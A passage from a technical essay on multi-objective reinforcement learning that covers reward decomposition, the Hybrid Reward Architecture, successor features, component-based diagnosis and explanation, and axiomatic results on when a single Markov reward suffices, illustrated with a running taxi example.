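The taxi shows how these assumptions can lead to different decisions. Give rides in A a weight of 0.35 and rides in B a weight of 0.65. The best plan is to move to B and ride twice, which scores 2 × 0.65 = 1.30, while three rides in A score 1.05. The summed values for the first action are:

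| Assumption about later actions | Ride first | Move first |
|---|---|---|
| Best for each component separately | **1.70** | 1.65 |
| All equally likely | **0.775** | 0.575 |
| Best for the weighted sum | 1.05 | **1.30** |

In the first row, the estimate for riding adds 3 × 0.35 for three rides in A and 0.65 for a ride in B, but the taxi could make that ride in B only by giving up two of the three in A. The taxi therefore rides first, and if it uses the same method at every step, it finishes with (3, 0). Separate learning makes this mistake whenever the weight on A is between 1/3 and 0.4. With equal weights, it overestimates both actions by the same amount and still chooses correctly, so a test with equal weights would not reveal the problem.

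Laroche and colleagues compared the assumptions in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man with two ghosts that move at random and 75 places where fruit may appear. They assigned a learner to each place. With separate learning and γ = 0.9, the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering γ to 0.4 gave nearly optimal play, as did the shared policy with γ = 0.9. The higher discount factor mattered when the experimenters added noise to the rewards. The shared policy then did better than separate learning, even when the noise in its rewards had 100 times the variance.

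In Pac-Boy, however, each learner saw only the player's position and its own piece of fruit, so it could only guess what the arbitrator would do next. The proof of optimality doesn't cover this case. Learning converged in every experiment that Laroche and colleagues ran, but they could not guarantee convergence. Giving every learner the full state restores the guarantee but removes much of the reason for splitting the reward.

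### The Hybrid Reward Architecture

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* presents the best-known system of this kind, in which the separate learners are the outputs, or heads, of one neural network. The basic version trains each head with a separate "max", an error Russell and Zimdars had pointed out fourteen years earlier. The design makes learning easier, but the paper acknowledges that the resulting policy, though reasonable, is generally not optimal.

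Splitting a reward into components can make values easier to learn. When an agent collects fruit, the best route depends on where all the fruit is, as in the travelling salesman problem, but the value of one piece considered alone is γ^d, where d is the distance to it. Laroche and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 positions from a small fruit-collecting game. The networks learned the separate values much more easily than the true optimal value, even though perfect knowledge of the optimal value would have given better play.

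*Hybrid Reward Architecture* tested its method on a 10 × 10 grid with fruit in five of ten possible places. It used one head for each place and compared the method with DQN, then a standard method, on the same network. Splitting the reward gave clearly better results. Restricting each head's input to the agent's position and one piece of fruit improved the hybrid method further but made DQN worse. The hybrid method did best when its heads evaluated a random policy instead of separately maximising their own rewards.

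The method became famous for its result in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. Each pellet, ghost and bonus fruit had its own component. The game has about 10⁷⁷ possible states, but each of the nearly 1,800 learners had to handle only about 1,000 states.

| Player | Score from a fixed start | Score from random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |

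The program received the positions of objects instead of raw pixels, but this alone doesn't explain its score. A3C, another standard algorithm, scored only 2,423 and 589 with the same object positions, after training on about five times as many frames. But the program had other help too, such as a separate set of learners for each maze. A version that also memorised successful sequences of moves reached 999,990 points, the most the game can display. It relied on the game always starting the same way, so this score is not evidence for splitting rewards.

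The Ms. Pac-Man scores also don't support separate maximisation, because the learners in that experiment evaluated a random policy. A random walk near a ghost often ends badly, so the summed values exaggerate the danger. When only a few pellets were left, the ghost penalties outweighed the pellet rewards and the program had trouble finishing levels. Its designers fixed this by rescaling the components that earn points.

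Later systems kept the separate heads but changed other parts of the method. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares the basic hybrid update with that of RD², a 2020 method that has a similar architecture but trains every head on the action that is best for the sum. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) describes another successor, which adjusts the component weights during training and can handle continuous actions such as steering angles.

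### Choosing among possible splits

A single reward R can be split into components in infinitely many ways, because adding any function f to one component and subtracting it from another leaves the total unchanged. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (Grimm and Singh, 2019) gives two examples of useless splits: n components that each equal R/n, and one component that equals R while the rest are zero.

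If the agent maximises the sum of the components, the split affects how easily it learns but not which policy is best. With other welfare functions, the split can change the best policy. Suppose the taxi company records only the number of rides, and the welfare function takes the minimum component. If the designer assigns half of every ride to each component, a plan with three rides in district A gives (1.5, 1.5) and ranks first. If the designer splits the rides by district, the same plan gives (3, 0), and a plan with one ride in each district ranks first because it gives (1, 1). Both splits give the same total for each plan, so data on total rides cannot show which split is right.

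Grimm and Singh propose two criteria for a useful split. The agent should be able to obtain each component without obtaining the others, and no component should be trivial. Let π_i\* be the best policy for component i, and let U_i^π(s) be the expected discounted total of component i under policy π from state s. With starting states drawn from a distribution μ, and leaving out some optional weights, the formulas are

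$$J_{\text{independent}}=\mathbb E_{s\sim\mu}\Bigl[\sum_{i\ne j}U_i^{\pi_j^*}(s)\Bigr],\qquad J_{\text{nontrivial}}=\mathbb E_{s\sim\mu}\Bigl[\sum_i U_i^{\pi_i^*}(s)\Bigr].$$

Despite its name, J_independent should be small. It measures how much of one component the agent collects while pursuing another. The score of a split is J_nontrivial − J_independent. For a taxi that earns 1 for every ride, the scores are:

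| Split | J_nontrivial | J_independent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By district | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Half of each ride to each component | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 | 0 |
| Everything to one component | 3 + 0 = 3 | between 0 and 3 | between 0 and 3 |

The last row gives a range because every policy is equally good for a component that is always zero.

Grimm and Singh trained a neural network to find good splits automatically by dividing the reward in each state into shares. They tested it on a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in each corner. With two components, the network divided the grid into halves, and with four it gave each corner its own component. Some runs got stuck early with a component that was zero everywhere. Giving extra weight to the component closest to becoming trivial made this much less common.

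The method must be able to return the environment to chosen states, which is rarely possible outside a simulator. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) avoids this requirement. Its network predicts a probability distribution for each component's return, and training encourages the components to favour different actions. Averaged over three runs, it outperformed Rainbow, a strong single-reward method, on six Atari games. In Seaquest, where a submarine shoots sharks and rescues divers, one component learned to track surfacing with divers and refilling oxygen, and the other learned to track shooting. The submarine soon ran out of oxygen when the shooting component controlled it alone.

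These criteria suit the parts of a single reward better than they suit beneficiaries. If two neighbours use the same bus stop, any policy that serves one also serves the other. J_independent would therefore count against giving them separate components, even though they are two people with separate claims. For beneficiaries, the reward must be split according to who is affected.

Some splits have a purely technical purpose. In *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) call the components *channels* and describe several ways to build them. One channel can hold the positive rewards and another the sizes of the negative ones, with weights of 1 and −1. Each channel then contains only non-negative numbers, which helps an algorithm that uses logarithms. Channels can also separate rewards by size. If small, medium and large rewards have weights of 1, 10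 and 100, a reward of 50 becomes (0, 0, 0.5). This keeps every channel between 0 and 1, but the weight of 100 also multiplies any error in the third channel's estimate. Several channels can also be copies of the same reward, with weights that add up to 1, so that the agent can combine different ways of estimating one value.

In Fatemi and Tavakoli's algorithm, all channels learn from the action that is best for the total. They warn that a single channel's value therefore has no meaning by itself, such as the expected return from that channel. This seems too strong once the policy has stopped changing, because each channel's target then evaluates one fixed policy, and its value is the channel's expected return under that policy. That return may still not be very useful if the channel is defined only as "rewards between 1 and 10".

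### Successor features

A split can also help an agent reuse what it has learned when its goal changes. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a factory whose production lines stay much the same while the prices of its goods change. They write the reward as a weighted sum of *features*, $r=\boldsymbol\phi\cdot\mathbf w$. Here **φ** could be the quantity of each product and **w** the prices. The *successor features* of a policy are the expected discounted totals of these features:

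$$\boldsymbol\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^{t-1}\boldsymbol\phi_t\;\Big|\;s_1=s,\,a_1=a\Bigr],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\boldsymbol\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot\mathbf w$$

This is the same additive decomposition, with the features as components. When the weights on the features change, the agent can compute the new value of every stored policy by multiplying and adding.

It can also combine the stored policies. *Generalised policy improvement* takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy π₁, …, π_n:

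$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\max_k Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)$$

Barreto and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as good as every stored one. If the stored values contain errors of up to ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε when γ = 0.9. Like the mistake at the fork, the rule takes a maximum over several values. But each Q^{π_k} measures the whole reward under a single policy, so the agent could achieve it, whereas separate learning adds component values from different policies.

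The successor features of the taxi's two useful policies, counted from the start of the run, are (3, 0) and (0, 2). With weights of 0.35 and 0.65, the policies' values are 1.05 and 1.30. If the weights change to 0.5 each, the values become 1.5 and 1, and the taxi can switch policies without further learning.

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, show that learning successor features and learning with linearly weighted vector rewards are the same problem. If each feature is a component of the reward, the successor features **ψ** are by definition the vector of expected returns, so an algorithm that learns one also learns the other. An agent needs to store only the policies on the convex hull, which for the taxi are the two just mentioned. Their algorithm chooses which weights to train on until it has the whole hull. Generalised policy improvement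 then gives an optimal policy for any new non-negative weights without further training.

There can be one feature for every possible transition, equal to 1 when that transition occurs and 0 otherwise. In that case, **ψ** gives the expected discounted count of each transition, much like an occupancy measure, and **w** is the table of rewards. Any reward that depends only on a single transition can be written this way, but a large process would need a huge number of features.

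An agent can therefore try to learn a smaller set. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) shows that the rewards from earlier tasks can themselves serve as the features. According to Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) in *It's a matter of timescale*, research on successor features looks for richer features and keeps the weights linear, while research on vector rewards usually starts with a few expert-chosen components and allows nonlinear welfare functions. A nonlinear function of a single step's reward can become one more feature, but in general a nonlinear function of accumulated totals cannot. Learned features may predict rewards well, but they have no built-in meaning, so nobody can say whose interests a given feature represents.

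### Diagnosing an agent

Components with known meanings can help engineers find out why training has gone wrong. A single value estimate may be too low for many reasons, and looking at its parts narrows them down. Researchers at Sony AI and the University of Texas tested this idea in *Value Function Decomposition* by modifying soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for continuous actions, to predict each component separately while training one shared policy.

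They first checked whether the extra predictions made the agent worse, using eight simulated control tasks with ten training runs each. A simple version performed worse than the original algorithm. One cause was a safeguard against overestimation, in which soft actor-critic trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate. Taking the lower estimate for each component made the total too low, so they instead took all the components from whichever network had the lower total. They also adjusted training so that progress on one component would not undo progress on another. With both changes, the new algorithm did slightly better than the original overall.

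To measure how strongly each component affects the agent's decisions, they introduced a quantity called *influence*. It compares the direction in which the algorithm would adjust an action with and without component i. If Q_{¬i} is the total value without that component and λ is a step size, the influence is

$$I_i=\lambda\,\bigl\lVert\nabla_a Q-\nabla_a Q_{\neg i}\bigr\rVert=\lambda\,\bigl\lVert w_i\nabla_a Q_i\bigr\rVert.$$

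The second form follows from the additive decomposition. It shows that influence depends on how steeply a component's value changes with the action, not on how large that value is. A component that gives a reward of 100 whatever the agent does has no influence.

In one run of a task where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, forward progress had the most influence most of the time. The penalty for falling had the most influence twice, once when the robot was about to fall into a pit and once when it had reached an obstacle it could not pass and stood still to avoid falling.

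The researchers then used the components to find and treat three problems:

- **A missing input.** In a spacecraft-landing task, the predicted reward for landing stayed flat at the end of each run, though it should have changed. The simulator waited for many steps after touchdown before paying the reward, and during that time the agent's observations did not change. Adding a measure of how long the craft had been still improved the prediction.
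- **An impossible prediction.** The crash component could only be zero or negative, but the agent sometimes predicted a positive value. A constraint on its sign corrected this, though it did not improve the landings.
- **A penalty that discouraged exploration.** Early in training, the walking robot fell far more often than it moved forward, and it learned to stand still. The researchers set the weight of the falling penalty to 0.01 at first and raised it to 1 during training. Over ten runs, the robot made more forward progress early on.

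These demonstrations use familiar tasks that the algorithm could eventually solve without help. The component values also describe only the current policy. An engineer can calculate that policy's value under new weights, but must retrain the agent to see how it would behave with them.

### Explaining a choice

The same values can help to explain a decision to someone who did not build the agent. Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed in 2019 to compare two actions component by component. Their *reward difference explanation* is

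$$\Delta_i(s,a,b)=Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,b).$$

A positive difference is a reason for choosing a over b, and a negative one is a reason against it.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, applied this to a robot arm that must pick up cubes, not bowls, in a fixed order of colours. One component scores colour and the other shape. In their example, the robot selects a point on a blue cube. The alternatives are another point on a blue cube and a point on a red cube:

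| Choice | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected point, blue cube | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Alternative point, blue cube | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
| Alternative point, red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

Compared with the red cube, the selected point is 0.540 better on colour, which outweighs being 0.229 worse on shape. Compared with the other point on a blue cube, it is 0.020 worse on colour and 0.090 better on shape.

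The component differences must add up to the difference between the totals, so the figures are easy to check. Lu, Zhao and their colleagues also passed the figures to a language model so that users could ask questions about them. The printed prompt lists the shape differences as −0.09 and −0.279. If −0.09 were correct, the selected point would be worse than the other blue point on both colour and shape, yet its total is 0.070 higher. An automatic check of the sums would have caught the error before the language model used it in an explanation.

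Explanations of this kind are reliable only if all the components share a policy. At the fork, learning each component separately gives the risky option a value of (1, 1) and the safe one (0.75, 0.75). The explanation would be that the risky option is better by 0.25 on both components, but the agent will actually get 1 on one component and nothing on the other. Lu, Zhao and their colleagues avoid this by training every component on the action that is best for the sum.

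Even correct component values don't show when the rewards will arrive. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits them again by time. It estimates each component's expected reward h steps after the action, for each future step h. Multiplying these estimates by γ^h and adding them up gives the usual action value. For the taxi plan with total (1, 1), the explanation would list (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), which shows that district B's reward arrives only at the last step. The same method can give the probability of an event, such as a collision, at each step.

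If the process never ends, the list has to be cut off after some number of steps H. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, this changes each component's value by at most γ^H/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and H = 50, the change is at most about 0.05.

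## Testing whether a single reward number would be enough

Algorithms for a single reward number are simpler and better understood, so it is worth checking whether one number could express the same preferences as several components. If the components are combined as a weighted sum, the designer can always add them up into one reward. Other ways of combining them may have no single-number equivalent.

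### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues explain why this *reward hypothesis* matters. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If he was right and the hypothesis is true, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

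Silver, Singh and colleagues went further in *Reward is enough* (2021), arguing that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Their best argument is that maximising even a simple reward requires many abilities in a complex environment. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and stop other squirrels from stealing them.

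Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). Their strongest objection is that an agent that maximises one number may behave unsafely whenever doing so gains it enough elsewhere. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) take up this objection in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*.

The two papers partly address different questions. An agent might become very capable by maximising one number, even if no single number could express the trade-offs that its owners want. A designer needs to know whether a single number can express those trade-offs, and there are mathematical results on this question.

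### Conditions for a single number

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences instead of rewards. Suppose an operator compares *lotteries*, each of which assigns probabilities to possible runs. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an operator ranks lotteries by the expectation of one number, called *utility*, exactly when the preferences meet four conditions, or axioms:

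- *Completeness*: the operator can compare any two lotteries, even if the answer is that they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same coin toss between B and C. This holds for every C and for any weighting of the coin. If A and B are equally good, so are the two coin tosses.
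- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, there is a break-even probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These axioms give a utility to each whole run. We can then define the reward for each step as the amount that step raises the utility. But calculating this amount may require the full history of the run, whereas a *Markov* reward depends only on the latest step.

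A Markov reward needs one more condition, which concerns time. Write t·A for an event t followed by a continuation A. Putting t in front of two continuations must multiply the difference between their utilities by some factor γ(t) from 0 to 1, and the factor must be the same for every pair of continuations:

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\bigl[u(A)-u(B)\bigr]$$

Bowling and colleagues state this as a condition on lotteries so that it doesn't presuppose a utility function. When γ(t) = 1, a fair coin toss between "t, then A" and B must be as good as one between "t, then B" and A. The event t is equally likely in both lotteries, so the condition requires that the operator not care whether t delays A or B.

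The reward follows in one step. Let B be the empty run, give it a utility of 0, and write r(t) for u(t). The equation becomes

$$u(t\cdot A)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(A),$$

which is how returns add up in an ordinary decision process. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five conditions hold exactly when some Markov reward gives the operator's ranking, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step. They have also published a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean.

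Their method for constructing the reward can also show when no such reward exists. It converts stated break-even probabilities into utilities and computes each discount factor as u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. Suppose the taxi operator's answers give one ride in A a utility of 1 and two rides a utility of 1.5. Then γ is 0.5, and three rides must have a utility of 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. If the operator's answers imply any other value for three rides, no Markov reward fits them.

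Judging each run by its worse-served district violates the condition on time. After a first ride in A, the taxi can either give two more rides there or move and give one ride in B. Without the first ride, these continuations give (2, 0) and (0, 1), which both have a minimum of 0. With it, the totals are (3, 0) and (1, 1), with minimums of 0 and 1. The difference between the minimums is therefore 1 with the first ride and 0 without it, so the equation would require 1 = γ × 0.

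The four original axioms still hold, because the operator maximises the expected value of one number, the minimum for the run. A single reward number is therefore enough if the state also records the rides given so far. The reward at each step is the increase in the minimum, which is 0, 0 and 1 for the plan that ends with (1, 1).

### When averages over runs matter

Now suppose an operator applies the minimum to the average totals over many runs. Always riding in A averages (3, 0) and moving to B averages (0, 2), so the two plans tie at 0. If a coin toss between each plan and moving to B replaces that plan, the averages become (1.5, 1) and (0, 2), with minimums of 1 and 0. The operator now prefers the first option, which violates independence. Recording past rides doesn't help, because no way of scoring individual runs gives expected scores that match this operator's ranking.

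Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study objectives that depend on expected returns. They prove that a single reward number can replace the vector and preserve the ranking of all policies, with the rest of the process unchanged, only if the objective ranks policies in the same way as some weighted sum of the components. In the taxi example, the minimum ranks the mixture with value vector (1.2, 1.2) above both (3, 0) and (0, 2). No single reward can produce this ranking, because under a single reward a mixture's value lies between the values of the plans in it. The theorem is related to Harsanyi's theorem in welfare economics, which the next section discusses.

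Skalse and Abate apply their theorem to four objectives:

- maximising the components in strict order of priority;
- maximising the smallest component;
- maximising the number of components that reach a threshold;
- maximising one component after another has reached a threshold.

None of these welfare objectives can be reduced to a single reward number except in degenerate cases. For example, maximising the smallest component needs only one number if the same component is the smallest under every policy.

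A single reward is always enough if it only has to make one particular deterministic policy optimal, rather than give the same ranking of all policies. For example, giving the taxi a reward of 1 for each action that matches the plan ride, move, ride makes that plan optimal. But the designer has to know the best plan in advance, which leaves little to learn. Skalse and Abate also point out that training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly too.

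Representing an attitude to risk can require either adding memory to the state or using a vector reward. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. An agent that maximises the expected square root of its total reward has this preference, since √5 is about 2.24 and half of √11 is about 1.66. No Markov reward on the original state can express such a preference in general, because the value of further reward depends on how much the agent has already received. A Markov reward can express it if the running total is added to the state.

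A penalty on variance is harder to handle. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose whichever reward it did not receive first, making the total always 1. They attribute the difficulty to the condition on time and recommend a richer state. That works for this example, but a variance penalty also violates independence. If the score is the mean minus the variance, a certain 0 and an even chance of 0 or 2 (mean 1, variance 1) both score 0. If each option is then replaced with a certain 2 half the time, the first becomes an even chance of 0 or 2 and still scores 0, while the second becomes a 75% chance of 2 and a 25% chance of 0, which scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Ranking every policy by this score therefore requires expectations of both the total and its square.

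### Sets of acceptable policies

A designer may want only to say which policies are acceptable, without ranking them. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. In one of their examples, a process has two states with two actions in each, and a policy is acceptable if it chooses different actions in the two states.

Suppose the process alternates between the two states whatever the agent does. A policy's value is then the sum of a contribution from each state, so the values of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal, the unacceptable ones must be optimal too, so no single Markov reward can make exactly the two acceptable policies optimal.

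Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, separates them with two components and a minimum for each. Action 1 pays (0, 0), action 2 pays (1, −1) and γ is 0.9. A policy is acceptable if its value vector is at least (2, −8):

| Policy | Value vector | Meets both minimums? |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | (0, 0) | No, the first entry is too low |
| Always action 2 | (10, −10) | No, the second entry is too low |
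| Action 1, then 2, alternating | about (4.7, −4.7) | Yes |
| Action 2, then 1, alternating | about (5.3, −5.3) | Yes |

Miura's general conditions compare the policies' occupancy measures. A vector reward with a minimum for each component can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies exactly when no unacceptable policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of the acceptable policies' measures. When this holds, one component per unacceptable policy is enough. A single component works only if no weighted average of the unacceptable policies' measures equals a weighted average of the acceptable policies' measures. In the example, the two sets of measures have the same unweighted average, so one component fails.

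Deterministic policies always meet the condition for a vector, as long as no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one. Randomised policies may not meet it. For example, if the taxi operator accepts always riding in A and accepts moving to B, but objects to choosing between them at random, no vector reward with minimums can express this.

Adding memory also solves the two-state example. If the state includes the agent's previous action, a reward of 1 for switching makes both acceptable policies optimal. Bowling and colleagues show that this preference violates the condition on time, and note that Abel and colleagues later resolved it by enlarging the state. So the example shows that a Markov reward on the original state can be insufficient, but it doesn't show that the reward must be a vector.

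In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in a state that neither reaches. The two policies produce the same behaviour, so no reward can distinguish them, however many components it has. Skalse and Abate discuss a related kind of instruction, such as always being *able* to return to the starting state. These instructions depend on what the agent could have done as well as what it did. Skalse and Abate prove that ordinary rewards usually cannot express them.

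### Strict priorities and constraints

Continuity rules out strict priorities. Suppose the taxi operator thinks that no number of rides could justify any additional risk of a fatal crash. The operator prefers three safe rides to one, and one safe ride to a crash. Continuity requires a break-even probability at which a gamble between three safe rides and a crash is exactly as good as one safe ride. No such probability exists for this operator, because the gamble is worse than one safe ride if it has any chance of a crash and better if it has none.

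Melvin Hausner proved in the 1950s that preferences without continuity still have an expected utility, but the utility is a vector and the comparison is *lexicographic*. As in alphabetical order, the first entry decides, and the second matters only if the first entries are equal. Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how many entries are necessary.

Shakerinava and colleagues identify a case that requires exactly two reward numbers. One outcome, the disaster, must be so bad that any lottery with a chance of it, however small, is worse than any lottery without it. Continuity must hold among the other outcomes. The disaster then has utility (−1, 0), and a safe outcome has utility (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility. The expected value of the first entry is minus the probability of disaster.

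For decisions over time, they add the condition that past events don't change preferences about the future. If a continuation has expected utility (u₁, u₂), then putting a step with reward r in front of it gives

$$\bigl(u_1,\;(1+u_1)\,r+\gamma u_2\bigr).$$

Since u₁ is minus the probability of disaster, 1 + u₁ is the probability that the rest of the run is safe, and the reward is multiplied by this probability. For example, with a reward of 5, γ = 1 and a continuation worth (−0.1, 8), the result is (−0.1, 8 + 0.9 × 5) = (−0.1, 12.5).

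No finite penalty for crashes gives a single reward number the same effect at every crash probability. Suppose the taxi can give one ride safely or attempt three rides with a crash probability of one in a thousand. The penalty has to be worth about 2,000 rides to make the safe plan better. If the crash probability is one in a million, it has to be worth about two million rides.

However, a large enough penalty does make the right policy optimal in a finite process that the designer knows completely. Such a process has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so there is a smallest non-zero difference in risk between them. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that simpler scalar rewards may be enough when the environment is fixed. They also say that objectives which cannot be traded off at all may be uncommon in practice. Few operators would want an agent with strict priorities,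 because it would give up any number of rides to lower the crash risk by one in a billion.

Designers more often set a *constraint*. In a constrained decision process, the agent maximises the expected total of one component while the expected totals of others must reach set levels. Suppose the taxi must maximise rides in A while averaging at least one ride in B. Choosing between (3, 0) and (0, 2) by a fair coin toss gives (1.5, 1) on average. The best deterministic plan that meets the constraint gives only (1, 1), so the optimal policy has to randomise.

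The best policy also depends on where runs start. If half of all runs start in B, the taxi can meet the requirement on those runs alone, so when it starts in A, it should always ride there. By contrast, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in a process with lexicographic rewards, a single deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every start, provided that later rewards are discounted.

The difference arises because constraints violate independence as well as continuity, as Bowling and colleagues show. In the taxi example, (0, 2) is better than (3, 0) because only (0, 2) meets the requirement. Mixing each option equally with (0, 2) leaves (0, 2) unchanged but changes the average for (3, 0) to (1.5, 1). That average meets the requirement and has more rides in A than (0, 2), so the preference reverses. Strict priorities violate only continuity, and the standard results about optimal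 policies don't depend on continuity.

### Options that people cannot compare

Completeness can fail as well. In reinforcement learning from human preferences, people compare pairs of runs, and researchers often discard a pair if the person cannot choose. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats "incomparable" as a separate answer from "equally good". An answer of "incomparable" may show that the objectives conflict, as when one car journey is faster and the other is safer. If the other axioms hold, such preferences correspond to a vector utility in which one run is better than another only if the first Pareto-dominates the second.

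Learning from these answers is harder than learning from ordinary comparisons. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more components, no model that handles clear conflicts sensibly can have a convex training objective, so training may end at a solution that is not the best. People may call two runs incomparable because they lack information or don't understand the question. A designer should rule out these explanations before adding components.

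### Whether a best policy exists

Comparing policies under a vector reward requires a way to rank value vectors, and some rankings have no best policy. Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, in *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a single choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Choosing the first with probability p gives (p, 1 − p). If the utility of (x, y) is 1/|x − y|, or 0 when x = y, then moving p closer to one half raises the utility without limit, but at exactly one half it drops to 0, so every policy has a better alternative. They prove that if the utility function is continuous, there is an optimal stationary policy for each starting state.

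Different starting states may still call for incompatible policies. In another of their examples, the first step pays (1, 0) and leads to a choice between (2, 20) and (3, 1). The utility function is √(x² + 1) + y/20, and there is no discounting:

| Evaluated from | Choosing (2, 20) | Choosing (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The start | 4.16 | **4.17** |
| The second step | **3.24** | 3.21 |

An agent that plans from the start intends to choose (3, 1), but it will choose (2, 20) if it evaluates only future rewards at the second step. This conflict arises even though the function is smooth and increases in both components. It cannot arise with a weighted sum or any strictly increasing function of one.

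Rodriguez-Soto and his co-authors also ask which preferences a utility function can express. Suppose three actions give rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the first component has strict priority. The function 10x + y correctly ranks (1, 1) highest but gets other comparisons wrong. The agent can randomise among the actions to get an expected reward of (0.51, 0.49) or (0.5, 1). Under strict priority, (0.51, 0.49) is better, but it scores 5.59 and (0.5, 1) scores 6. A large enough weight on the first component would correct this comparison but fail on a closer one.

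A function that only has to identify the best policies is much easier to find. In a finite process, one exists whenever the preferences are complete and transitive and every state has a best attainable value vector. But the proof constructs it by giving positive scores to the best vectors and 0 to all others, so someone would have to find the best vectors first, and a learning agent couldn't use the scores to work out how to improve. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) extends the analysis to utility functions applied to each run separately.

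Vectors are only one alternative to a single Markov reward. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of specifying an objective in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They count one as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the other can. Reward machines, for example, switch between reward functions as events occur, and linear temporal logic uses formulas such as "eventually reach the depot". Each can express a task that the other cannot, and neither can express everything that a nonlinear function of expected return can. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can efficiently optimise objectives written in the most expressive formalisms in general.

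### A test for the designer

The axioms suggest questions that a designer can put to whoever holds the preferences:

| Question | Problematic answer | What the specification needs |
|---|---|---|
| Can you rank any two plans, or call them equally good? | No, some are incomparable | A vector, with a set of undominated policies to choose from |
| If two plans are equally good, do they stay so when the same third plan replaces each of them half the time? | No, the averages matter | A vector, with a welfare function or constraints on expected totals |
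| Is there a risk of the worst outcome small enough to accept for an ordinary gain? | No | A vector with strict priorities, or a large penalty if the process is fixed and known |
| Does the value of what happens next depend on what has already happened in the run? | Yes | A richer state; one number is enough if the other answers cause no problem |
| Does it matter what the agent would do in situations that never arise? | Yes | A different kind of objective, because extra components won't help |

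If none of the answers is problematic, a single reward number on the original state is enough. The question about past events is the easiest to misread. A single reward number can still work for someone who wants every run to serve both districts. The agent has to keep track of two totals, but these can be added to the state, which a later section then calls the *augmented state*.

A designer may still want to keep the components separate if nobody knows the right trade-off yet. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a mining company that can follow its usual plan or take a gamble that might produce much more. If it mines too little, it breaks a contract, pays a known penalty and suffers some harm to its reputation. If the company could put a figure on that harm, it could use a single reward number and include the amount mined so far in the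 state. Otherwise, it can train policies for a range of figures and let its managers choose after seeing what each policy does.

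## Choosing the point at which the components are combined

A designer who keeps several reward components must still choose when to combine them into one number using the welfare function W. The designer can apply W to the rewards at each step, to the total of each run, or to the average total over all runs. Unless W is a weighted sum, this choice can change which policy is best.

### Three criteria

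With **R**_t for the reward vector at step t and **G** for the return vector, the criteria are:

- *per-step welfare*, which applies W to each step's reward and adds up the results, $\mathbb E_\pi\bigl[\sum_t\gamma^{t-1}W(\mathbf R_t)\bigr]$;
- *expected welfare*, which applies W to each run's total and averages the results, $\mathbb E_\pi[W(\mathbf G)]$;
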